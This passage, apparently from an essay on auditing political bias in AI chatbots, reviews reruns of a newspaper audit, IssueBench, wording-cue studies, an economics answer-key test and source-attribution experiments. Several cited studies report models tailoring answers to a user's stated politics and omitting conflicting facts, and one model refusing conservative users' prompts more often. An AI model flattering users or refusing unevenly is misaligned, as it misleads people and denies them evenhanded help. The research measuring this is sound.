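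The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on what it calls conservative principles, did so in 50 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 7 per cent and included both sides in the other 93. Each model gave 30 answers, so a single answer changes its figure by 3.3 percentage points, and the 95 per cent margin of error for GPT-5.5's result is roughly 14 points either way.

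The author of the rerun put the questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 again and removed one feature of the test at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The newspaper's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
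| As above, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The rerun with the newspaper's full instructions gave results close to the published ones, so the later differences come from the changes and not from a failure to reproduce the test.

#### Removing the word limit

A 30-word limit leaves little room for a second side, and removing the limit moved 18 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers out of the left-only category. But balance is still possible within it. Gemini gave both sides in 28 of its 30 answers under the same rule, and the invented reply on tariffs, which argues against them but mentions wartime industries, has 29 words. A short limit makes the model choose what to drop, and if GPT-5.5 usually drops the conservative argument, that is evidence about its priorities. The critic objects that hardly any real user asks for so short an answer, but voice assistants and search summaries also give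 short answers, so the condition is less artificial than the critic suggests.

Answer length matters in any study of reasoning, since a model that writes longer final answers after thinking may cover both sides more often simply because it has more space.

#### Removing the other instructions

The next step had the largest effect on GPT-5.5, although none of the sentences it deleted mentions politics. Lifting the word limit had mattered more for Claude Opus 4.8. The critic expected the sentence setting the reading level to be responsible, since simple language discourages caveats. But when the critic tested the sentences separately, the ban on a title seemed to matter more, probably because it contains the word "essay", which suggests a genre that argues for one side. Rewording the ban to avoid that word appeared to support this explanation, but both differences were within the margin of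 error.

The rerun shows that GPT-5.5's balance depends heavily on harmless-looking instructions, but not which instructions best represent ordinary use. Developers get no system prompt by default, whereas people who use a company's own app usually get answers shaped by that company's system prompt, so testing without one isn't obviously fairer.

#### Dropping the fringe questions

In the last step, the critic dropped questions on which fewer than 30 per cent of either party's supporters backed their side's answer. The critic reused GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions from the previous run, so only the set of questions changed.

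The published percentages are consistent with 150 answers before the filter, five for each question, and 95 after it. If so, 51 of GPT-5.5's answers were left-only before the filter and 15 were afterwards. This means 36 of the 55 discarded answers were left-only, or 65 per cent, compared with 16 per cent of those kept. The 15 could come from as few as three questions, each answered the same way five times.

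There is a good case for the filter because most Republicans would say no to the discarded question about conquering territory, so a model that says no is not taking the left's side. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which was that it could strengthen the economy. The newspaper gave Gemini credit for balance for including this argument.

One objection to the filter is that the 30 per cent threshold is the critic's own choice, and a threshold of 20 or 40 might have kept a different set of questions. The filter also removes positions that a government holds but few of its voters share, and users may particularly want a fair account of those. It also treats popularity as the test of a legitimate view, which an auditor who cares about evidence would not accept. It is sensible to publish results for both sets of questions, as the critic did.

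#### Looking for a preference

A both-sides label only requires an answer to mention two sides, so the critic had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 grade the 95 remaining answers more strictly. They looked for any sign that an answer preferred the left's arguments or gave the right's too little consideration. They found at least some leftward preference in 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5 gave no substantive case for the right in 21.1 per cent of its answers.

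The wording of some questions made a left-leaning verdict more likely. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach or academic freedom should prevail. Defending academic freedom therefore counted as left-leaning, although many conservatives would also defend it. To allow for this, the graders also judged each answer's overall politics from its evidence, framing and recommendation. On this measure, 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. Claude Opus 4.8's answers were even-handed in 81.1 per cent of cases and centre-left in 15.8 per cent.

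The graders were newer models from the two companies whose models they were grading. The critic had each grader check the other's scores, also read a sample by hand, and reported agreement of 85 to 94 per cent between the graders. Small grading errors could not turn 72.6 per cent into a balanced result, but they could affect how mild the preference appears, since that depends on where a grader draws the line between "somewhat" and "solidly".

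The newspaper's 80 per cent fairly describes very short essays by GPT-5.5 on that list of questions. The risk of hearing only the left's case is closer to 15.8 per cent for someone who wants an overview of a mainstream dispute, while 72.6 per cent is the relevant figure for someone who reads to the end and takes the model's advice. None of these figures shows whether the preference is justified.

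Results from one audit may not generalise to another, as Grok 4.3 shows. It gave more left-only than right-only answers in the newspaper's test, but leaned right about four times as often as left in NewsBench, the audit with rules written by journalists and policy experts. Both tests used the same version of the model, so the questions, scoring rules and settings must account for the difference.

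### Why an even-handed model still takes sides when it has to choose

GPT-5.5's tendency to present both cases and then favor one also helps explain why a model can do well on paired prompts and still score left of center on a questionnaire. In a paired test, the user chooses which side the model argues, so a model that gives "oppose" a probability of 0.7 on rent control can still write equally good essays for and against it. A forced-choice questionnaire doesn't allow a both-sides answer, so the model has to pick a side itself.

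Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, shows how training can produce the habit of giving balanced answers. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and to the version Meta had trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The base model completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and described Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, as a disaster. The trained version called abortion a complex topic and listed arguments on both sides, and it explained Medicare for All in neutral terms.

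Tam argues that the left lean in published tests may be an artefact of forced choice, because the tests don't allow the qualified answers that trained models would otherwise give. That is plausible for a single questionnaire with an odd selection of statements. It is harder to accept as a full explanation, because models with no real preference would give scattered answers when forced to choose, whereas the tested models have leaned the same way on several questionnaires, on parliamentary motions and on survey questions. Forced answers also matter in practice whenever a user says "just tell me which is better". To cover both situations, an auditor can also ask for a recommendation with each pair of essays and report the two results separately.

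### Testing requests that people really make

Companies and newspapers write their own audit questions, and real users may ask for quite different things. Several of the researchers who had shown how unstable Political Compass scores are went on to build a test from actual requests. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of conversations with language models, and proceeded in four steps:

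1. They removed messages that were not in English or clearly irrelevant, such as requests for computer code, and used GPT-4 to find about 32,100 that concerned political issues.
2. A program grouped similar messages. From the groups, the researchers drew up 212 issues and wrote each in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".
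3. Annotators took the requests for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank. They kept the users' spelling, so one template asks for a "poeem". This produced 3,916 different templates.
4. The researchers combined everything, which gives 212 × 3 × 3,916 = 2,490,576 prompts.

The researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers to each prompt. A model grader, Llama 3.1 70B, placed every answer on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Measured against human labels, the grader scored 0.77 on F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. Most errors were confusions between "only" and "mostly". When the researchers merged those steps, the score rose to 0.88.

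A model has a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to the neutral form receive the same label. All eight models, which date from 2024, had a default stance on more than 70 per cent of issues. GPT-4o mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues, but 69 of those stances were neutral. It wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion but in favour of gender-inclusive language and of cutting carbon emissions, which also divide Americans. On some issues, such as racism and domestic violence, hardly anyone would want a neutral text.

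The positive and negative versions of the prompts test whether a user can override the model's default stance. GPT-4o mini mostly complied with requests for positive texts on 167 issues and with requests for negative texts on 197. On issues where its responses to neutral prompts were most favourable, it was less likely to write a purely negative text when asked. A default stance can therefore also affect users who have already chosen a side.

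Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using answers from volunteers on a political website. They subtracted the share opposed from the share in favour, giving a score from −1 to +1. The models' scores were about 0.3 away from Democrats' on average and 0.8 away from Republicans'. The models were often more one-sided than the party they resembled. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats split almost evenly, at −0.04, while the models scored around −0.5. Twenty issues and a self-selected group of voters are weak evidence for the exact distances, but the difference between the distances to the two parties is large.

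Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, have since applied the method to newer models, adapting it to the Swedish election of September 2026. They tested six models on 107 policy proposals, using 77 translated templates. ChatGPT's model wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 did so on only nine, and wrote purely supportive text on 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal.

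The wording probably explains much of that last result. A typical "neutral" prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already favours one side. On average, essays from the models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing the country's gender recognition law (+0.79). Few voters would hold both views, so these models seem to have been following the prompt. Grok's essays opposed the third gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), a consistent conservative position that is much better evidence of a slant.

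Bruinsma and colleagues also measured each model's average distance from the eight parties in parliament. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but no model's distances to any two parties differed significantly. The Social Democrats' closeness may also reflect the scoring method rather than the models' politics. The study codes a party's position as 1 or 2 points from neutral, depending on how strongly the party holds it, so a model that wrote perfectly neutral text on every issue would be closest to whichever party most often chose "agree" over "completely agree". The human check of the model grader was unfinished when the study came out.

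## Separating the model's slant from the wording of the question

A model may argue for a proposal only because the prompt asks for reasons to adopt it, as the Swedish essays showed. Any measured answer reflects both the model's own slant and its response to cues in the prompt, such as one side's vocabulary, an assumption built into the question, or a hint about the user's politics. To isolate the slant, a tester has to vary the cues and see what stays the same in the answers.

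### How a model with no slant can look slanted

Suppose a test contains ten questions about immigration. Eight refer to "undocumented migrants" and two to "illegal immigrants". Scores run from −2 (left) to +2 (right). Model A has no lean, but its answers move half a point towards whichever side's vocabulary the question uses. Its average score is

(8 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.3,

which looks like a mild left-wing slant. Model B gives the same answers in either vocabulary and leans left by 0.3 on every question, so it also scores −0.3. The two models come apart when the tester changes the mix of wordings:

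| Wording of the ten questions | Model A | Model B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Eight left, two right | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Five left, five right | 0 | −0.3 |
| Two left, eight right | +0.3 | −0.3 |

When most of a test's statements lean the same way, a model's general tendency to agree or disagree can also look like a political position, as it does on the social axis of the Political Compass Test.

### Terms, assumptions and biographies

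*Framing the Narrative* compares three kinds of cue in the same models. (OpenAI's emotionally charged questions combine all three, so they cannot show which one moved an answer.) For a neutral baseline, the researchers used questions from national election surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, which avoid openly partisan wording. They then wrote versions that favoured each side:

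| Cue | Pro side | Anti side |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Contested terms | Military aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion" | Military aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation" |
| Built-in assumption | Immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits | Immigration lowers wages and takes American workers' jobs |
| User biography | The user is a Black man in his 40s with a secondary education, and liberal | The same man, but conservative |

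The test covers ten topics and ten models: seven open models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Answers receive a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores closer to the pro side. Liberal biographies moved answers towards that side, so "pro" roughly means "left" here. Three model graders scored the free-text answers of up to 50 words. The researchers switched reasoning off in Qwen 3.6 and the three commercial models.

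All three cues moved answers in the expected direction. The table shows the lowest and highest gap between pro and anti versions among the models:

| Cue | Forced choice | Free text |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Contested terms | 0.16 to 1.55 | 0.25 to 0.92 |
| Built-in assumptions | 0.34 to 1.26 | 0.70 to 2.21 |
| Stated ideology in the biography | 0.61 to 1.48 | Not tested |

Swapping the terms made the open models change sides on 16.9 per cent of matched questions, and the commercial models on 4.2 per cent. The commercial models differed widely, however. Under forced choice, GPT-6 Luna changed sides on 20.9 per cent and the other two on less than 1 per cent. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a term like "unprovoked invasion" contains a claim about who started the war.

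Contested terms had a larger effect under forced choice in nine of the ten models, while assumptions had a larger effect on free text in eight. The researchers had predicted larger effects in free text throughout. Assumptions may have had a strong effect partly because the free-text questions ask for one side's case. A model asked how immigration lowers wages can explain the argument without favouring any policy.

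The effect of contested terms hardly differed between the three countries. It varied much more by topic, from 0.28 points on immigration to 1.10 on Gaza, so word choice affects a slant score for immigration less than one for Gaza.

In the biographies, stated ideology mattered far more than race, gender, age or education. The results leave out refusals, which were unevenly distributed. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 per cent of prompts with a conservative biography and 16.2 per cent of those with a liberal one. When the researchers kept only the questions it answered for both kinds of user, its gap fell slightly, from 0.61 to 0.58. The study excludes Gemini from this part because 41 per cent of its biography prompts produced no usable rating.

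### Why pro-side wording moved answers further

On average, pro-side wordings moved answers by +0.74 points from the survey baseline, while anti-side wordings moved them by only −0.23. These averages cover contested terms and assumptions, both answer formats, and nine models. The design cannot establish whether the difference arises because the models already lean towards the pro side and so follow its cues more readily.

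The baseline may be off-centre. The midpoint between the two shifted positions is (0.74 − 0.23) / 2 = 0.255 points above it. If both sets of cues are equally strong and the models respond equally to both, the models' prior is about a quarter of a point closer to the pro side than their answers to the survey questions indicate. But the pro-side wordings may be stronger. The survey questions also differ in content from the reworded ones, and the models answered the survey questions only under forced choice.

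Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found the opposite asymmetry in six models that also leaned left. They put the same survey questions to each model with no introduction, as a "progressive Democrat" and as a "conservative Republican". On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' in the following shares:

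| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
| :- | :- |
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model already close to Democrats has little room to move closer. A left-leaning prior could explain a large response to left-wing cues, because the model favours them, or a small one, because the model has little room to move further left. The asymmetry alone is therefore poor evidence for the size or direction of a prior.

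A more informative result in *Framing the Narrative* is that, under forced choice, the open models' average agreement was 4.29 out of 5 with pro-side claims and 2.47 with anti-side claims. Reversing the second figure so that disagreement counts as a pro-side answer gives 6 − 2.47 = 3.53. Both scores are above the neutral 3, so the models leaned towards the pro side whichever side's claims they were judging. Averaging the two scores gives 3.91 and cancels any general tendency to agree. Part of this lean may reflect accuracy, though, because the two sides' claims may not be equally true.

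### Whether any prompt is neutral

Törnberg and Schimmel also question the idea of a neutral baseline. They asked models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity was not stated, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one. When asked to describe this unidentified asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

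The lean might instead explain the guess, if the models are attributing their own preferred answer to the asker. Törnberg and Schimmel also report that models with a stronger left lean moved further right for a conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. But they tested only six models, and the lean and the shift both include the model's starting position, which can produce a correlation by itself.

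Which kind of ordinary person asks the question seems to matter little. On the 30 most partisan questions, presenting the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers by at most 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If a model leans left because it predicts that the user leans left, people who reveal nothing about their politics still receive left-leaning answers. That lean counts as a prior under the definition used here, whatever its cause.

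### Users who state their politics

Researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an article from the research funder FAPESP's news agency, reports that 20 models were left of the midpoint by default, some only slightly, and that Grok 4.1 was to the right. All 21 moved towards the user's political position when it was given.

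The researchers measured this movement with a "chameleon index". Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest index, and Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano had the highest. A model that gave every user the same slanted answer would still have a low index. Answers to left-wing and right-wing users differed more on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions. According to La Banca, the adapted answers were not factually wrong but left out facts and opinions that conflicted with the user's view.

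Users can reveal their politics through a label or through an opinion, and models may respond differently to each. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tests the two separately. The researchers showed 13 models a neutral news event, then added a description of the user's political group, an opinion with no such label, or both. They scored answers from −10 to +10 and calculated how much further right the answers were with right-wing cues than with left-wing ones:

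| Model | Group label only | Opinion only |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |

The negative figure means Kimi moved away from the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, those that responded more strongly to labels tended to respond less strongly to opinions (correlation −0.76). A test that used only opinions would therefore miss how strongly Kimi adapts to users. The figures for labels may be higher than in ordinary use, because the system prompt described the user and then told the model it was writing an analysis for that user.

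### Paraphrases and opposing arguments

Unlike a political cue, a paraphrase gives the model no reason to change its answer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes, mostly outside the United States, using three wordings for each. Every model reversed its stance on at least one issue. Mistral 7B did so on 11 issues, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 on only one each. In total, the models reversed their stance in 42 of 216 model-issue pairs.

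Some of these reversals may reflect random variation in the model's answers rather than sensitivity to wording, because the researchers collected only one answer per wording, at a temperature of 0.9.

Alali and colleagues then tried four larger changes: adding an argument against the model's stance, adding arguments for both sides, reversing the question, and translating it into a local language. Each time, they took the majority answer over the three wordings. The majority answer never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations. GPT-5 first answered that demands for democracy were the main cause of the Arab Spring, but reversed its answer after a short counterargument. No model's majority answer changed on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether the blockade of Qatar was justified. A model can have a firm prior on one issue and hardly any on another, and an average over all issues would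 hide this difference.

### Personas and "political plasticity"

Telling a model to play a character shows which positions it can produce. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 short character descriptions and had them take the Political Compass Test as each character. The positions of the smallest models covered 14 to 35 per cent of the chart, while those of the largest covered up to 49 per cent. When the researchers added a right-wing authoritarian label, every model moved in that direction. A left-wing libertarian label moved three of the four smallest models to the right on the economic axis. The larger models' wider range shows that they can imitate more views, but it is weak evidence of their own slant.

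*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as a model's capacity to adapt its answers to context from the user. The researchers gave models sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, followed by a new yes-or-no question, and measured how far the models' answers shifted across 200 new questions. The samples had a clear effect, but instructions in the system prompt mostly did not.

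The researchers then reversed the questions so that "yes" became the less liberal answer. Most models then shifted in the wrong political direction, and only Gemma 2 and the two small GPT-5 models still shifted as expected. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that some models recognised the type of questionnaire from their training. A model that was adapting to the user's politics would shift in the same political direction after the question was reversed, so measures of adaptability need balanced questions as much as measures of slant do.

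### Which part of the score is the prior

A tester can estimate the prior by averaging the answers to several neutrally worded paraphrases, with no information about the user and no assigned character. The average of matched left-wing and right-wing wordings provides a check. If both averages fall on the same side of neutral, and the lean is larger than the variation between paraphrases, a tester may call it the model's prior on that issue. If the averages differ in size, the tester should report both. Here are four invented cases on the scale from −2 to +2:

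| Left wording | Neutral wording | Right wording | Average of left and right | Conclusion |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.8 | A left-leaning prior that the wording does not overturn |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | A left-leaning prior that is weaker than the effect of wording |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −0.1 | A left-leaning prior somewhere between −0.4 and −0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | No prior, only a response to wording |

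The difference between a model's answers to the left and right wordings of a question is its response to vocabulary and assumptions, and belongs in a separate column. Any shift that occurs when the prompt states an ideology or opinion, or assigns the model a character, also belongs in a separate column. If a study used only one wording, its score measures the model's lean under that wording, and can't show how much of that lean is the model's own slant.

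## Testing whether a slant distorts judgements of fact

To test whether a slant makes a model less accurate, researchers need questions with known answers, including some where the evidence supports what the left expects and others where it supports what the right expects. Opinion questions can't test this. A model that supports raising the minimum wage may still give accurate answers about the effects on pay and jobs, and someone who disagrees with it may just care more about jobs. Using questions with known answers also avoids the conflict between accuracy and balance, because an answer that matches the evidence is correct whichever side it favours.

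### Published findings as an answer key

A study by Lee and colleagues, first released in April 2026 and since revised, takes its questions from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers in eight leading economics and finance journals. Each question describes a setting, a cause such as a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, and an outcome such as employment. The model must predict whether the original paper reported a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect or mixed effects.

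A language model then labelled each finding with the effect that supporters of government intervention would expect and the effect that free-market supporters would. Its instructions were to ignore the paper's result and to give the two sides different expectations only when the disagreement came directly from their views on government and markets. For example, the two sides would get different expectations for the effect of a minimum wage on employment, but not for the effect of an oil price shock on inflation.

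This left 1,056 contested findings, about a tenth of the collection. The published result matched the pro-government expectation in 507 of them and the pro-market expectation in 371. These 878 can show which way a model leans. The models did badly on the other 178, which matched neither side. Judging by the reported averages, closed models (those available only through a company's service) got about one in five right, and open models about one in ten.

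People also find the task hard. On a small set of economics questions in *EconCausal*, three economists averaged 35.6 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for closed models. A wrong prediction about one study therefore doesn't show ignorance of economics.

### The accuracy gap and the direction of errors

Lee and colleagues use two measures:

accuracy gap = accuracy when the evidence favours intervention − accuracy when it favours the market

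error-direction score = share of errors leaning towards intervention − share of errors leaning towards the market

Suppose a model gets 381 of the 507 pro-intervention findings right (75.1 per cent) and 223 of the 371 pro-market findings (60.1 per cent). Its accuracy gap is +15.0 points. It has made 126 errors on the first group and 148 on the second. If every wrong answer is the other side's expectation, 148 errors lean towards intervention and 126 towards the market, so the error-direction score is

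(148 − 126) / 274 = +8.0 per cent.

The accuracy gap and the error-direction score have different neutral points because there are more pro-intervention findings than pro-market ones. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time in both groups has a gap of zero, but it makes about 152 errors on pro-intervention findings and 111 on pro-market ones, so its error-direction score is about −15 per cent. This helps explain why Llama 3.1 8B has a gap of +9.3 points but an error-direction score of −3.9 per cent.

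### What the 20 models did

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention. The average gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. The table shows half of the models:

| Model | Accuracy, evidence favours intervention | Accuracy, evidence favours market | Accuracy gap (points) | Error-direction score |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9% |
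| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3% |
| Grok 3-mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 | +14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 | +10.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2% |

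Gemini 3 Flash and the two Claude models lean slightly the other way. With this many findings, the margin of error on one model's gap is about six points, so it is more accurate to call these three even than pro-market. Several of the newest models in the study have some of the smallest gaps.

The gap also varied by field, from 20.2 points in healthcare to 1.0 in trade. Only 38 of the findings concern trade, so the 1.0 figure is rough.

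Rewording the prompt changed the results much less than it does on the Political Compass. Lee and colleagues tested 16 of the models with six versions of the prompt, some of which changed which side came first. The average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 for open ones. Showing the model one related finding as an example did not reliably correct the slant. When the evidence favoured the market, a pro-market example lowered the share of pro-market answers by 4.6 points on average.

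### Could something other than slant produce the gap?

Pro-market findings may be harder to predict. To check this, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of every finding from 1 to 5, then matched 352 findings on each side by field and difficulty. The models were still more accurate on the pro-intervention findings. However, GPT-5 mini has its own accuracy gap of 9.7 points. If it rates pro-market findings as more difficult because of its own slant, the matching removes some of the slant it was meant to isolate. The ratings may also miss real differences in difficulty, in which case the remaining gap could overstate the slant.

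A tendency to give certain answers could also be mistaken for political slant. On the economics questions in *EconCausal*, models correctly predicted 80 per cent of increases but only 66 per cent of decreases. If increases made up 70 per cent of the pro-intervention findings and 40 per cent of the pro-market ones, this difference alone would create an accuracy gap of about four percentage points. A regression by Lee and colleagues suggests that the actual effect is small. After adjusting for the model, field and difficulty, the odds of a correct answer were 1.58 times as high for pro-intervention findings as for pro-market ones. Adjusting for the published answer as well reduced this to 1.50.

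Models also produced most of the labels. GPT-5 mini extracted the findings from the papers, and three other models filtered them. Three economics professors, two of them among the benchmark's authors, then checked 206 findings. They approved 86.6 per cent of those that had passed the filter, and scored the direction of the effect at least two out of three in 97.6 per cent of all 206, so the answer key looks sound. The labels for what each side expects depend more on how the labelling model characterises the two camps. Its input also included each paper's title, which can reveal the result. Random mistakes in these labels would shrink the gap, but a tendency to assign the more plausible-sounding effect to supporters of intervention could enlarge it.

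The hardest objection to dismiss is that what economists choose to study and what journals publish may have skewed the collection of findings, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 878 findings, 58 per cent favour intervention. A model that learned similar proportions in training, and relies on them when uncertain, will be more accurate on pro-intervention findings even if it has no political slant.

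This could account for much of the average gap. Closed models got about 69 per cent of the 878 findings right and about 272 wrong. If those errors split evenly between the two directions, the model would miss 136 of the 507 pro-intervention findings and 136 of the 371 pro-market ones, a gap of about 10 points. The study found a gap of 8.5 points. For open models, the same calculation gives about 13 points, and the measured gap was 14.2. The calculation assumes that wrong answers are always in the opposite direction, which is not quite true, but the measured error-direction scores also average only +2.3 per cent for closed models and +7.3 per cent for open ones. Matching the two groups in size doesn't answer the objection, because the model would have learned the proportions before the test.

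Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 3-mini are harder to explain this way, because their errors lean clearly towards intervention. For the other models, the accuracy gap is better evidence of what users will experience than of what causes the gap. Someone who asks an average closed model about a policy will get a wrong answer about 36 per cent of the time if the evidence favours the market, and 28 per cent of the time if it favours intervention. Either way, the answer will look like a summary of research, so the user has little reason to suspect a slant.

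### Reasoning and misleading evidence

The study does not compare reasoning settings. Its prompt specifies a format in which an explanation follows the prediction. A chat model that follows this order makes its prediction before explaining it, so the explanation cannot serve as prompted reasoning for that prediction.

*EconCausal* does vary the amount of reasoning, on sets of 100 questions, but does not separate the results by ideology. In one task, the prompt included a finding from a related study but deliberately misstated its direction. Raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to low improved its accuracy. However, when GPT-5's effort was raised from low to high, or thinking was switched on in Claude Haiku, accuracy fell by 9.7 points on average and agreement with the false finding rose by the same amount. More reasoning can therefore make a model rely more on a misleading cue. Neither paper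 tests whether more reasoning widens or narrows the accuracy gap.

### The same text under another name

Information about an author is another cue that can change a judgement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 50 short statements each on 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. It did so ten times: once with no author named, and nine times with the statement credited to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. This produced 192,000 ratings. The bias for each credited author is

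average rating with that author − average rating with no author.

When no author was named, average agreement was mostly above 90 per cent. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's ratings by 6.2 points overall. On international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 was not statistically significant. DeepSeek rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to a person from China.

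Hostility to China does not fully explain the effect. Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the statement was attributed to "a person from the USA". DeepSeek gave slightly higher agreement ratings to statements about Gaza when they were credited to a Chinese author. Germani and Spitale think that the models associate people with their government's position and rate a statement lower when it does not fit that position.

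The models agreed closely when no author was named, so Spitale concludes that "there is no LLM war of ideologies", according to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. But the models were judging statements that they or similar models had written as "the right position" on each topic, so they may have agreed because they share a slant. The ratings also measure agreement, so they do not show that naming an author made any model less accurate.

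Later work supports the idea that the fit between author and message matters. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an experiment in which models rated the strength of arguments credited to different political groups. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.36 when it was credited to CODEPINK, a left-wing antiwar group, and 0.64 when it was credited to College Republicans. It rated a civil-rights argument 0.74 and 0.72 respectively. If the model had simply marked CODEPINK down, both arguments should have scored lower under that name. The experiment had no version without a named source, so it cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the national-security argument's rating or College Republicans' name raised it.

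Loi argues that models should not always ignore the author. When readers cannot check a claim themselves, a conservative institute's support for a carbon tax can be informative because it goes against the institute's expected position. But models apply this idea inconsistently. In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 raised its rating of an argument for reforming Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing from 0.65 to 0.75 when the credited author was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the credited author was Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat. Both politicians appeared to be arguing against their usual position, but the model treated this as a strength in Lindner's case and a weakness in Esken's.

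Attributing a statement to a politician can also have a partisan effect, as crediting motions to another party did when models voted on them. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a model played characters with their own biographies and values, and judged social media posts attributed to Spain's three main party leaders. A rival's name lowered support for a post, but an ally's name rarely raised it. Because the model was playing characters, the result is better evidence of how it imitates voters than of its prior.

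The University of Zurich recommends running a text through a model twice, once with its source and once without. Testers could do something similar with the economic findings, crediting each one to a free-market think tank and then to a trade union. Because the correct answer is known, they could see whether the named source made the model less accurate or only less likely to agree.

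## Setting up a fair comparison with and without reasoning

A tester can take any of the measurements described so far twice, once with little or no reasoning and once with extended reasoning. The difference between the two scores is the effect of reasoning only if nothing else changed. In practice, something else often changes, such as the model's training, the prompt wording or the sampling settings.

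### Choosing the contrast

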